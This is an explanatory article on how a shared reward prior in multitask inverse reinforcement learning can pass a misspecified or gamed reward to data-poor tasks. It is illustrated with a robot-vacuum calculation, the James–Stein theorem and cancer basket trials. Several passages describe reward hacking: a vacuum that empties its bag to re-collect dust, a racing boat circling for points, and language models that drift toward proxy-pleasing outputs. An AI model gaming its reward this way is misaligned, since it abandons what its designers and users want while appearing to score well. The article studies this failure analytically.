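# Negative transfer when a shared reward prior spreads misspecification across tasks

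## How tasks come to share a reward prior

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by collecting as much as it can of a numerical reward, and its designers must supply the function that computes that reward. Sometimes a system must work out the right reward for many related tasks at once. A company whose robots clean fifty homes, for example, will have plenty of evidence about what people want in some homes and hardly any in others. The system can learn what the rewards have in common and use that as its starting belief in every home, which is called a *shared reward prior*. But if the reward in a well-documented task is wrong, the error enters the shared prior and spreads to tasks with too little data to correct it. This can cause negative transfer, in which a system uses data from some tasks to help with another and does worse there than if it had ignored them. Researchers have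 rarely tested this exact failure, so most of the evidence comes from related problems.

### A written reward is evidence of what the designer wanted

People write reward functions with particular situations in mind, and the functions can fail in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and her reward function covers both, but the robot then encounters lava. Her *true reward*, the function that captures what she wants, would penalise lava heavily. Her *proxy reward*, the function she wrote, does not account for lava, so a robot that maximises it may drive straight in. A proxy is a *misspecified reward* if it differs from the true reward in a way that changes behaviour, as this one does.

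Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the proxy as an observation about the true reward. Their central assumption is that a designer is likelier to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, where the true reward is the judge of "better". In symbols:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

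The reward here is a weighted sum of features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as the number of steps on grass. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ lists those features, $w^*$ holds the true weights, $\tilde{w}$ holds the proxy's weights, and $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment. The expectation is over the trajectories a robot would follow in $\tilde{M}$ if it optimised the proxy. The number $\beta$ is how skilled the designer is assumed to be. When $\beta$ is zero, the proxy carries no information about the true weights, and when $\beta$ is high, the designer almost never picks a poor proxy.

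By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate true reward, given the proxy, is proportional to the candidate's prior probability times this likelihood, once the likelihood is normalised over all the proxies the designer might have written. The exact calculation is usually intractable. One of the paper's approximations is to run the proxy in the training environment and treat the resulting behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert. So for inference, a written reward is much the same kind of evidence as a set of demonstrations.

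The training environment had no lava, so a proxy with any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The likelihood is therefore the same for every lava weight, and seeing the proxy leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged. In the experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. Robots that sampled possible rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the same caution would also make a robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

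That caution depends on a prior that stays wide where there is no evidence. If the robot instead uses a prior learned from other tasks, its behavior at the edge of the lava depends on what those tasks contained.

### From one task to many

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The problem has no unique answer because infinitely many reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. The Bayesian approach uses a prior to choose among them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how to learn that prior from several tasks at once.

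The model has three levels. The bottom level consists of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from someone who tends to choose actions of high value under the reward of the task at hand. The middle level is each task's own reward function. All these rewards come from one common distribution, which nobody knows in advance, so the top level is a *hyperprior*, a belief about which distribution it might be. Each demonstration narrows the estimate of its own task's reward, the rewards together narrow the common distribution, and the common distribution sharpens the estimate in every task. The estimate for a new task combines its own data with a prior fitted to the earlier tasks, as *Learning Probabilistic Relational Dynamics for Multiple Tasks* (2012) describes for a related model. The structure is much older than its use for rewards. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (2021),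 which applies it to choices among actions with uncertain payoffs, cites work by Lindley and Smith from 1972.

At the top level, empirical Bayes fits a single common distribution and treats it as correct. Hierarchical Bayes, the approach in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, uses a range of plausible distributions instead. The difference matters most with few tasks, when a single fitted distribution can look far more certain than it should.

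A shared reward prior relies on an assumption that statisticians call *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing data, one could shuffle the task labels without changing one's beliefs about the rewards. This is weaker than assuming that the tasks are alike, but it fails for someone who knows that a particular task has an easily fooled sensor.

Given exchangeability, the model can use *partial pooling*, a compromise between estimating every task alone and fitting one reward to all the data. It estimates each task from a weighted mix of the task's own data and what all the tasks have in common. This pulls estimates toward the shared mean, an effect called *shrinkage*, which is strongest for tasks with little data. For example, the estimate for a home with three demonstrations lands close to the mean, while the estimate for a home with a thousand hardly moves. The overall strength of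 shrinkage depends on the *between-task variance*, which is how much true rewards are assumed to differ from task to task. In the simplest case, the weights are ratios of variances. When the between-task variance is small, tasks with more data also have more influence on the shared mean.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the idea in small simulated environments. In one experiment, they divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks, and the multitask model's advantage over a learner that only imitated the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. In another, each task came with one demonstration of 50 steps. The multitask model improved as tasks were added, while a model that assumed one reward for all of them slowly got worse. The conditions were favourable, because the simulated rewards came from a common distribution and every demonstrator pursued the true reward, though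 noisily.

### The appeal when demonstrations are scarce

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) motivates sharing a reward prior with examples such as a door-opening robot, which will meet more kinds of door than anyone can demonstrate. A neural network flexible enough to compute rewards from images will overfit a handful of demonstrations unless it is constrained. The paper constrains it through *meta-learning*, which here means searching for initial network parameters from which a few steps of training on a few demonstrations lead to a good reward for a new task.

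Meta-learning a starting point for a reward network is closely related to shrinkage. In simple models, a few training steps from a learned starting point give the same answer as a Gaussian prior centred on that point. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence is only rough for deep networks, but the learned starting point still acts as a prior. They meta-trained on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, where an agent had to find objects or carry them between rooms, and then gave the system five demonstrations of each new task. On new tasks in familiar houses, it succeeded 77.3% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a reward network trained from scratch.

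In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool demonstrations from many agents, each with its own reward. Intended settings include online platforms and transport networks, where one commuter's record covers only a small fraction of the possible journeys. They assume that every agent's pattern of choices is a weighted combination of a few patterns common to all. Under that assumption, an agent need not visit every state, provided that others do and that their visits jointly determine the common patterns. The method can then estimate an agent's reward in states the agent has never visited. These estimates are also vulnerable to misspecification, because the agent's own record offers no direct check there on patterns learned largely from others.

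### What counts as negative transfer

A *source task* is one whose data inform the reward estimate of another, and the task that receives the help is the *target task*. To call a transfer negative one needs a baseline. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it by running the same algorithm $A$ twice, with and without the source data $S$, and comparing the expected error $R_T$ on the target:

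$$R_T(A(S,T)) > R_T(A(\varnothing,T))$$

$T$ stands for the target task's own data. The algorithm must be the same on both sides of the comparison, since otherwise a difference between two methods could be mistaken for harm caused by the sources. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) likewise compares against a predictor trained on the target alone. In reward learning, the error must be measured as a loss of *true* reward, because a system scored with the reward it has just learned can do very well even when that estimate is bad.

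Negative transfer occurs even in models built to avoid it. In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) collected 3,966 examples from 21 people and trained a hierarchical model to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. The training data for each target person consisted of 2 to 32 of their own examples, plus all the examples from one or more other people. Compared with training on the target person alone, adding data from similar people improved predictions and adding data from dissimilar people worsened them. Both effects faded as the target's own data grew. The model could share less between people who differed by raising its between-task variance, but a handful of examples was often too few to detect the difference.

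Sharing can also hurt reward learning. In the house experiments, Xu and colleagues also tried ordinary pre-training, which fits one network to the average of all the earlier tasks and then adjusts it to the new one. It succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for training from scratch, even though the same prior data had helped the meta-learner. Whether sharing hurts can therefore depend on how the system shares. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) studies learning the value of actions from logged data. Using all the sources caused material harm in 84 of 150 runs across five sample sizes, and a more selective method cut that to 21. A lower average error in the estimated values did not guarantee a better policy.

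Wang and colleagues observe that with no labelled target data, the baseline is so weak that almost any source will beat it. A target task can therefore inherit a seriously wrong reward and still count as having gained from the transfer under the definition of negative transfer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) also note in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* that without target labels, one cannot compute the gap between the transfer result and the baseline.

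### Sources that differ, sources that are biased, sources that are gamed

Zhang and colleagues list divergence between source and target and poor source data among the causes of negative transfer. For rewards, the second cause needs to be split further. Suppose a robot vacuum has months of logs from one home and five demonstrations from another.

The first household may want something different from the second. Perhaps nobody there minds noise at night, while the second has a baby. The logs are accurate, and the problem is applying them to another home, as with the dissimilar people in Rosenstein's work. Between-task variance is meant to handle this case. If enough homes differ on noise, the fitted variance rises and each home's estimate is pulled less strongly toward the mean.

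The first household's evidence may instead be *biased*. Suppose the owner wants clean corners but wrongly believes that a quick pass through the middle of the room cleans them, so he demonstrates that. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this kind of demonstrator, who consistently follows a reward close to the true one. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs. That is fairly reassuring when one person's reward is carried into new rooms, but the result does not cover a prior used for other people's rewards. More demonstrations make the wrong estimate more precise without removing the bias. If many owners share the mistake, pooling their demonstrations will not expose it, because they all agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat designers' errors as independent and leave systematic bias to future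 work.

A *gamed reward* is a misspecified reward that an agent can score highly on without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dust can tip out its bag and collect the same dust again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this case, along with a racing boat in a video game that circles to gather points and never finishes. They model such loopholes with two sensors that agree on every kind of training terrain but disagree over lava. A proxy reward that relies on one sensor works well until the agent reaches lava, and their method keeps open the possibility that the designer meant the other sensor. But if the agent already games the reward in the training environment, the central assumption of inverse reward design is false, and the inference treats emptying the bag as evidence of what the designer valued.

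This third fault is hard to see because the gamed task's own data look good. The logs are long, the scores are high and steady, and the data don't resemble the noisy or overfitted sources that Zhang and colleagues warn about. Partial pooling gives more weight to precise estimates, so the first home may largely determine the shared mean. An engineer would naturally check the dust total, but that measure has failed, so someone would have to look at the floor. The second home's data can do little to correct the error. If its five demonstrations come from a person pushing an ordinary vacuum that cannot empty itself, they fit "collect as much dust as possible" about as well as "leave the floor clean". As with the lava, the likelihood is nearly flat, so the inferred reward depends mostly on the prior from the first home.

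## A worked example with one gamed task and one data-poor task

A calculation with four homes is enough to show how partial pooling passes on a gamed reward. The example uses numbers chosen to produce this failure, so it can show what follows once a source task is gamed, but not how often that happens.

Suppose the robot vacuum's reward in each home is a weight $w$ times the grams of dust it removes, minus the minutes of noise it makes. The weight is the number of minutes of noise the household would accept to remove one gram of dust. In the target home, the true weight is 1. The five demonstrations there give an observed value of 1.0 with a standard error of 1, so they are also consistent with a true weight of 0 or 2. Three source homes have months of logs, and the observed weight in each has a standard error of 0.1.

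In a gamed home, the robot with the bag trick keeps running long after the floor is clean. A learner that treats this behaviour as evidence of the household's preferences will infer that the household accepts a lot of noise to remove very little dust. Its estimate of the weight will be far too high, even if the standard error is small.

### The shrinkage formula

The simplest model of partial pooling uses two normal distributions. A home's observed value $y$ scatters around its true weight $w$ with variance $s^2$, where $s$ is the standard error. The true weights scatter around a shared mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, the between-task variance:

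$$y \mid w \sim N(w, s^2), \qquad w \sim N(m, \tau^2)$$

Bayes' rule then gives an average of $y$ and $m$, each weighted by one over its variance:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{y/s^2 + m/\tau^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2} = (1-B)\,y + B\,m, \qquad B = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

The fraction $B$ is the strength of the shrinkage. (The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* derives the same formula but uses $B$ for the weight on the task's own data.) If $\tau$ is 0.5, $B$ is 0.8 in the target home and about 0.04 in a source home, so four-fifths of the target's estimate comes from the shared mean, compared with almost none of a source's.

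The shared mean is itself an estimate, usually an average of all the observed values with each home weighted by $1/(s^2+\tau^2)$. When $\tau = 0.5$, each source home counts nearly five times as much as the target.

### When pooling hurts

The natural measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the estimate and the true weight over many possible sets of demonstrations from the target home. Without pooling, it equals $s^2$. With pooling, and with the shared mean held fixed, it has two parts:

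$$(1-B)^2 s^2 + B^2 (m-w)^2$$

The first part is variance, which pooling reduces because the estimate relies less on noisy data. The second is squared bias, which pooling adds because it drags the estimate toward $m$. Pooling hurts when the squared bias is larger than the variance saved, that is, when $B^2(m-w)^2 > B(2-B)s^2$. Dividing by $B^2$ and substituting for $B$ gives

$$(m-w)^2 > s^2 + 2\tau^2$$

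If the model is right, $(m-w)^2$ averages $\tau^2$, which is well below this threshold, so pooling helps on average. It hurts a household whose true weight is unusually far from the shared mean, such as one with odd tastes. A gamed source can also make pooling hurt an ordinary household, because it moves the shared mean away from that household's true weight. With $s = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, harm begins once the shared mean is about 1.2 from the true weight.

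### One gamed source

In version (a), the three source homes have observed values of 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0, and the 6.0 comes from the robot with the bag trick. An engineer has fixed $\tau$ at 0.5, perhaps because earlier homes differed by about that much. The shared mean is 2.53, and the target's estimate is

$$0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 2.53 \approx 2.2$$

The bias is 1.22, or 1.49 when squared. The remaining variance is only 0.06, so the mean squared error is about 1.56, compared with 1.0 when using only the target's own data, which makes this a case of negative transfer. The system would still report a standard error of 0.5, half that of the unpooled estimate, so the less accurate estimate would appear more precise.

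Sharing starts to harm the target when the gamed value passes about 5. A gamed value of 4 would leave the target with an error of 0.59, which is still lower than its error without the sources. But if the third home had not been gamed and its value had been 1.1, the error would have been 0.06. So a gamed source can remove most of the benefit of sharing without causing negative transfer.

More data in the target home reduces the damage from pooling, but not always relative to the unpooled estimate. With four times as many demonstrations, the target's standard error falls to 0.5. The pooled error falls from 1.56 to 0.57, but the unpooled error falls faster, from 1.0 to 0.25, so pooling now more than doubles the error. The problem becomes trivial only when the target has about as much data as the sources, which gives an estimate of 1.05.

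Version (b) keeps the same sources but estimates the between-task variance instead of fixing it. The simplest method takes the sample variance of the three source values, 8.50, and subtracts the 0.01 that noise would produce, which gives $\tau^2 \approx 8.49$. Homes now appear to differ greatly, so $B$ in the target home drops from 0.8 to about 0.1 and there is almost no pooling. The target home's estimate is 1.13, with a mean squared error of 0.86, slightly better than without pooling.

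The more the gamed value stands out, the less the system shares between homes, which partly limits the damage. With this method of estimating $\tau^2$, the most damaging value for the third home is around 2.6, which pulls the target's estimate to 1.23. A value of 12 would pull it only to 1.07. In this example, no single gamed value makes pooling worse than using the target's own data alone. However, the system also stops learning from the two homes that weren't gamed, because all the homes share one between-task variance and the gamed home has inflated it.

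### Three gamed sources that agree

In version (c), the sources have observed values of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, and all three are gamed in the same way, which could easily happen if the robots are the same model and have learned the same exploit. The sample variance is 0.01, exactly what noise alone would produce, so the estimated between-task variance is zero. $B$ is then 1, and the target's estimate is just the shared mean, 3.99. The mean squared error is 8.9.

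The evidence looks very strong, because three independent homes, each with a long record, agree to within their standard errors. The system would report a weight of 3.99 with a standard error of 0.06, but the true weight is about 50 standard errors away. The model treats the three logs as separate evidence about what households want, but all three record the same flaw in the same product.

More demonstrations from the target home would barely help while $\tau^2$ stays at zero. The household would need to supply 300 times as many to bring the estimate halfway back, to 2.5.

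The target's observed value lies three standard errors below the sources' mean, and a test for conflict might catch that. But whether the estimate of $\tau^2$ reflects the conflict depends on how the system computes it. If it weights all four homes equally, $\tau^2$ is 2.0 and the target's estimate is 1.8. If it weights them by their precision, which is also common, $\tau^2$ is only 0.04 and the target's estimate is 3.8. Precision weighting gives the least weight to the home with the least data, which is the only home where the reward is not gamed.

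So between-task variance protects the target from errors that make the sources disagree, but it does little against errors they share, because the model pools more when the sources agree.

### The James–Stein guarantee and its limit

A famous theorem appears to rule out this sort of harm. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, considered $p$ unknown means, each with one unbiased, normally distributed observation of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own observation, and the expected total squared error is then $p$. They showed that if there are at least three means, a different estimator does better:

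$$\hat{\mu} = \left(1 - \frac{p-2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)x$$

Here $x$ is the list of observations and $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. The estimator pulls every observation toward zero. If all the true means are zero, its expected total error is 2, no matter how many means there are. The error rises toward $p$ as the true means move away from zero, but it always stays below $p$. The theorem does not require the means to be similar or come from a common distribution.

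With four or more means, one can shrink toward the average of the observations instead of toward zero and keep the guarantee. For $N$ means with equal standard errors, the estimated strength of the shrinkage is

$$\hat{B} = \frac{(N-3)\,s^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

When the observations are spread out, the denominator is large, so the estimator shares little. The same mechanism limited the damage in version (b).

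Efron and Morris (1977) explained the theorem to a general audience with baseball players' batting averages, which record how often a player's turns at bat end in a hit. Whatever the players' true abilities, a statistician who uses Stein's method can expect a lower total error when predicting their future averages, but the predictions for some individual players can be less accurate.

*James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* shows how much worse shrinkage can make individual estimates even when it reduces the total error. The chapter uses partly artificial data on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season and predicts each player's later batting average from his first 90 turns at bat. Shrinkage cut the total squared error roughly in half, from 0.0425 to 0.0218. The chapter then treats the later averages as the players' true abilities and simulates the early season 1,000 times. In these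 simulations, shrinkage was less accurate than the players' own early averages for four of the 18, the two best hitters and the two worst. For Roberto Clemente, the best hitter, the typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077, and all 1,000 shrunken estimates were below his true average of 0.346.

Clemente really was exceptional, whereas the target household is ordinary and only looks exceptional beside gamed sources. The arithmetic is the same, though, because the formula uses only the distance from the shared mean. According to the chapter, a baseball fan would have known not to pool Clemente with 17 ordinary hitters. The players were not exchangeable, and the fan would have known this from previous seasons, not from the 90 turns at bat. An engineer who knew about the bag trick would similarly know not to pool the target home with the gamed sources.

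A lower total can also hide harm in the reward example. Suppose the gamed home in version (a) has a true weight of 1, like the target. Pooling moves its estimate from 6.0 to 5.87, which is still a terrible estimate, but its squared error falls by 1.3. The target's error rises by only 0.56. Adding up the four homes, pooling has reduced the total error, even though it has spoiled the estimate in the one home that needed help. (Version (a) fixes $\tau$ in advance and so is not a James–Stein estimator, but a total can mislead in the same way with either.)

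The theorem also assumes unbiased observations, but a gamed home's observed value is an unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity. The basic version assumes equal variances as well, whereas the target's variance is 100 times that of a source. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, find that with unequal variances a guarantee can hold for every individual component, but only on average over true values drawn from the common distribution. Such a guarantee covers a randomly chosen home, but not a particular home whose sources are all gamed. Heavy-tailed and mixture priors are attempts to limit the loss in such cases.

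### From a wrong weight to wrong behaviour

A household cares about what the robot does rather than the squared error in a weight. A small change in a weight can sometimes change the robot's behaviour abruptly. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example in which an agent moves along a line and receives a reward of $c$ times its position. The agent should go right if $c$ is positive and left if it is negative. Changing $c$ from 3 to 2 doesn't affect the best policy, but changing it from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses it.

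The robot vacuum has thresholds of this kind. Suppose each pass over a room takes ten minutes. The first pass removes 20 grams of dust, the second another 5, and the third another 3. At the true weight of 1, the first pass is worth 10, the second loses 5 and the third loses 7, so the robot should clean once and stop. It will make a second pass if its estimated weight is above 2, and a third if the estimate is above 3.3. In version (a) it usually cleans twice. In version (c) it cleans three times, for a total true reward of −2, which is worse than not cleaning at all.

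The table gives the average true reward per room over many possible sets of demonstrations from the target home, with the source values held fixed. A robot that knew the true weight would earn 10.

| How the target's weight is estimated | Estimate | Mean squared error | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data alone | 1.0 | 1.00 | 6.1 |
| Honest sources (0.9, 1.0, 1.1), $\tau$ fixed at 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 9.8 |
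| (a) One gamed source, $\tau$ fixed at 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.56 | 5.9 |
| (b) One gamed source, $\tau$ estimated | 1.1 | 0.86 | 6.6 |
| (c) Three gamed sources, $\tau$ estimated | 4.0 | 8.94 | −2.0 |

In version (a), pooling raises the squared error by more than half but leaves the household only slightly worse off than using its own data would. The unpooled robot makes a different mistake, because its noisy estimate is often so low that it doesn't clean at all. The comparison could be quite different with other thresholds, so the error in the weight alone is a poor guide to the damage.

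A simple bound shows what else matters. Let $G$ be the dust removed by the best behaviour under the true weight $w$, and $\hat{G}$ the dust removed by the behaviour the robot chooses under its estimate $\hat{w}$. The chosen behaviour must score at least as well as the best one when $\hat{w}$ does the scoring, so

$$\text{loss of true reward} \le (\hat{w} - w)(\hat{G} - G)$$

A small error in the weight can therefore do a lot of damage if the robot can accumulate a large amount of whatever the weight overvalues. Optimisation makes this more likely because it searches for behaviours that do so.

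Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version of the contrast between smooth values and jumpy behaviour. If the reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, the value of the best available behaviour changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. With a discount of 0.99, that is up to 100 times the change in the reward. But when two actions are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy from one to the other. If they are tied under the true reward, the switch loses almost no value. The loss is large when a wrong reward makes a bad action look as good as the right one, as with the second pass at a weight of 2.

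Xu also reports training a language model with three reward models, covering safety, human values and general quality. A slight change to the safety model alone led to large shifts on benchmarks for both safety and human values. The result is suggestive, but "slight" is the paper's own description, and the experiment doesn't show that a tie between actions caused the shifts.

Further optimisation can also make a helpful reward harmful. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that across a wide range of environments, optimising a proxy tends to raise the true reward at first and then lower it. The robot in version (c) follows this pattern, gaining 10 on its first pass and losing 12 on the next two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar process in language models, where training shifts probability toward outputs that score well on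 the proxy but worse on the true objective.

Wrong weights are often harmless, however. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested four rewards that included all the right considerations but gave one of them the wrong weight. As they increased the size of the agent's neural network, the true reward fell in only one of the four cases, a traffic simulation with too small a penalty for changing lanes, where it fell abruptly. In an Atari game, the misweighted reward did no harm as the network grew, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward. Across their experiments, more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, even when the two were strongly correlated.

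Capability matters for the robot vacuum too. If its battery lasted only ten minutes per room, the robot in version (c) would clean once and earn the full 10, even though its weight is four times too high. The error would show up only with a better battery.

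## Cancer basket trials in which one tumour type does not respond

The best-studied example of partial pooling going wrong comes from cancer research. A basket trial gives one drug to patients whose cancers began in different organs but share a mutation. Some of these cancers are so rare that a trial may find only seven or eight patients with a given type, so statisticians have developed ways for small groups to borrow data from larger ones. If one type of tumour doesn't respond to the drug, borrowing data from types that do can make the drug look effective against it.

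Each group of patients corresponds to a task, and its true response rate corresponds to the true reward. Because no group's data are gamed, the trials show what pooling does when tasks differ, but not what it does when a source is gamed.

### The model on the log-odds scale

Thall, Wathen and colleagues proposed the standard model in *Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes* (2003), and Berry, Broglio and colleagues applied it to trials with several patient groups in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations* (2013). If $y_j$ of the $n_j$ patients in group $j$ respond, and the group's true response rate is $p_j$, then

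$$y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \theta_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}, \qquad \theta_j \sim N(m, \tau^2)$$

$\theta_j$ is the log-odds of a response. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Log-odds can take any value, so a normal distribution over them never produces a rate below 0% or above 100%. The rest of the model is the same as for the four homes, with a shared mean $m$ and a between-task variance $\tau^2$. Both $m$ and $\tau^2$ have priors, and the estimates come from random sampling because there is no simple shrinkage formula for patient counts.

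Thall and colleagues designed their version for a trial of the drug imatinib in ten subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue. The trial would stop enrolling patients with a subtype once the probability that its response rate exceeded 30% fell below 0.005. Doctors would first apply this rule after eight patients. In one worked case, five subtypes had no responses among eight patients each, and the other five had one response each. The trial would stop enrolling patients with the subtypes that had no responses. If the other five had two responses each instead, it would keep enrolling them. Poor results in other subtypes could also stop enrolment. A subtype with one response out of eight continued in the first case, but stopped when five larger subtypes had only two responses among 23 patients each.

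Thall and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the subtypes belong to one disease and results in one may be informative about another. But a patient's chance of being offered the drug then depends partly on how well it works in patients with other subtypes.

### Vemurafenib and colorectal cancer

The drug vemurafenib blocks a protein that drives tumour growth in people with the BRAF V600 mutation. About half of melanoma patients with this mutation respond to it. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of the drug in 122 patients with other cancers that carried the mutation. For solid tumours, a response meant shrinkage of at least 30% on scans. The trial's designers regarded a response rate of 15% as low and 45% as high.

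| Cohort | Responses / patients assessed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis | 6 / 14 | 43% |
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | 8 / 19 | 42% |
| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | 2 / 7 | 29% |
| Bile duct cancer | 1 / 8 | 12% |
| Colorectal cancer | 0 / 10 | 0% |
| Colorectal cancer, with a second drug (cetuximab) | 1 / 26 | 4% |

Hyman and colleagues analysed each cohort separately, without borrowing information between them. Other trials have pooled all their patients as if the response rate were the same for every tumour type. *Bayesian Interim Analysis in Basket Trials* (Huang, Chu and Lu, 2023) gives the example of the trial of Vitrakvi, a drug for tumours with a different genetic fault.

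Fitting the hierarchical model to the five cohorts that took vemurafenib alone shows what borrowing would have done. The table below gives the results for different fixed values of $\tau$, with a flat prior on the shared mean. If the typical response rate is 29%, a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that about two-thirds of cancer types have rates between 20% and 41%, and a $\tau$ of 1 widens that range to between 13% and 53%.

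| Assumed difference between cohorts | Colorectal estimate | Lung estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 0% | 42% |
| $\tau = 1$ | 11% | 38% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 19% | 34% |
| Complete pooling ($\tau = 0$) | 29% | 29% |

Later evidence allows a rough check of these estimates. The review *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* lists three other studies that gave colorectal patients vemurafenib or a similar drug alone. The response rates were 5% of 21 patients, 11% of nine and 0% of 18, or about two responses in 48 patients. The estimate of 19% exceeds the 15% that the trial's designers considered low. If the true rate is around 4%, the estimate is more than four times that, and even the milder shrinkage at $\tau = 1$ gives a worse estimate than the raw figure of zero.

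The same shrinkage that makes another estimate worse would have improved the lung cohort's, as happened with the baseball players. *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer With BRAF V600* reports a response rate of 37.1% after the cohort grew to 62 patients. Both partially pooled estimates are closer to this than the original 42%.

An earlier trial had found that vemurafenib did little for patients with colorectal cancer, and laboratory work had suggested that these tumours resist the drug by switching on a second growth signal. The basket trial added cetuximab to block that signal, with little success. Anyone who knew this research therefore had reason not to treat the colorectal cohort as exchangeable with the others, though data from its ten patients alone could not have shown why. Exchangeability is still a sensible starting assumption for many cancers. *BRAF-targeted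 therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours*, a review, reports that early data from basket trials showed consistent responses to drugs of this kind in more than 20 types of tumour.

### How often borrowing produces a false positive

The true response rates in a trial are unknown, so statisticians use simulations to estimate how often borrowing leads to wrong conclusions. A false positive means declaring the drug effective in a group where it isn't. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect.

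In an influential 2013 simulation study, *Borrowing Information across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, Freidlin and Korn found that outcomes from ten or fewer groups don't contain enough information to determine whether the hierarchical model should borrow between them. They still saw a use for simple pooling where there is strong reason to expect the drug to work equally well in every group.

Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, based their simulations on a planned trial with one group of patients for each of four cancer types. Each group had up to 30 patients, and the trial could drop a group early if the drug looked ineffective after 10 or 20 patients. They treated a 20% response rate as ineffective and 35% as the target. They set the threshold for declaring success so that each method gave 10% false positives when the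 drug worked in no group, and ran 5,000 simulated trials for each combination of true response rates.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is for Chu and Yuan's own method, which is described below.

| True response rates in the four groups | Measure | Separate analysis | Hierarchical model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | False positives | 10% | 10% | 10% |
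| 35%, 35%, 35%, 35% | Power | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| 20%, 20%, 45%, 45% | False positives | 10% | 40% | 11% |
| 20%, 45%, 45%, 45% | False positives | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 35% | False positives | 10% | 26% | 13% |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 35% | Power | 72% | 57% | 69% |
| 20%, 30%, 30%, 30% | False positives | 10% | 52% | 20% |

Borrowing information across tumour groups helps when the drug works equally well in all of them. In that case the hierarchical model detects the effect 97% of the time, compared with 72% for separate analyses with the same number of patients per group. But if the drug works well in three groups and fails in the fourth, the hierarchical model declares it effective in the fourth 55% of the time. A different prior on the between-group variance lowered that only to 49%.

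When only one of the four groups responds, the hierarchical model produces more false positives in the other three. It is also more likely to miss the effect in the group that responds, because the other groups pull its estimate down.

When two groups had response rates of 45% and two had rates of 20%, the hierarchical model overestimated the lower rates by about five percentage points on average. This modest error quadrupled the false positives because the trial uses a threshold to turn each estimate into a yes or a no. The robot vacuum's second pass depended on the same kind of threshold.

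### Why more patients don't settle the between-task variance

The between-task variance describes how groups differ, so the sample size for estimating it is the number of groups. Chu and Yuan point out that enrolling more patients in each group doesn't overcome this limit. Even a trial large enough to measure the response rates of four groups perfectly would have only four numbers from which to estimate the variance. Under the normal model, a 95% confidence interval would run from about a third of the observed variance to 14 times it. With ten groups, it would still run from about half to more than three times the observed variance.

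The vemurafenib cohorts are also small, so their results barely distinguish between cohorts that differ widely ($\tau = 1$) and cohorts that don't differ at all ($\tau = 0$). Averaged over the possible values of the shared mean, the results are less than three times as probable at $\tau = 1$ as at $\tau = 0$. The prior on $\tau$ therefore has a large influence on how much the model borrows, and the colorectal estimate is 11% at $\tau = 1$ but 29% at $\tau = 0$.

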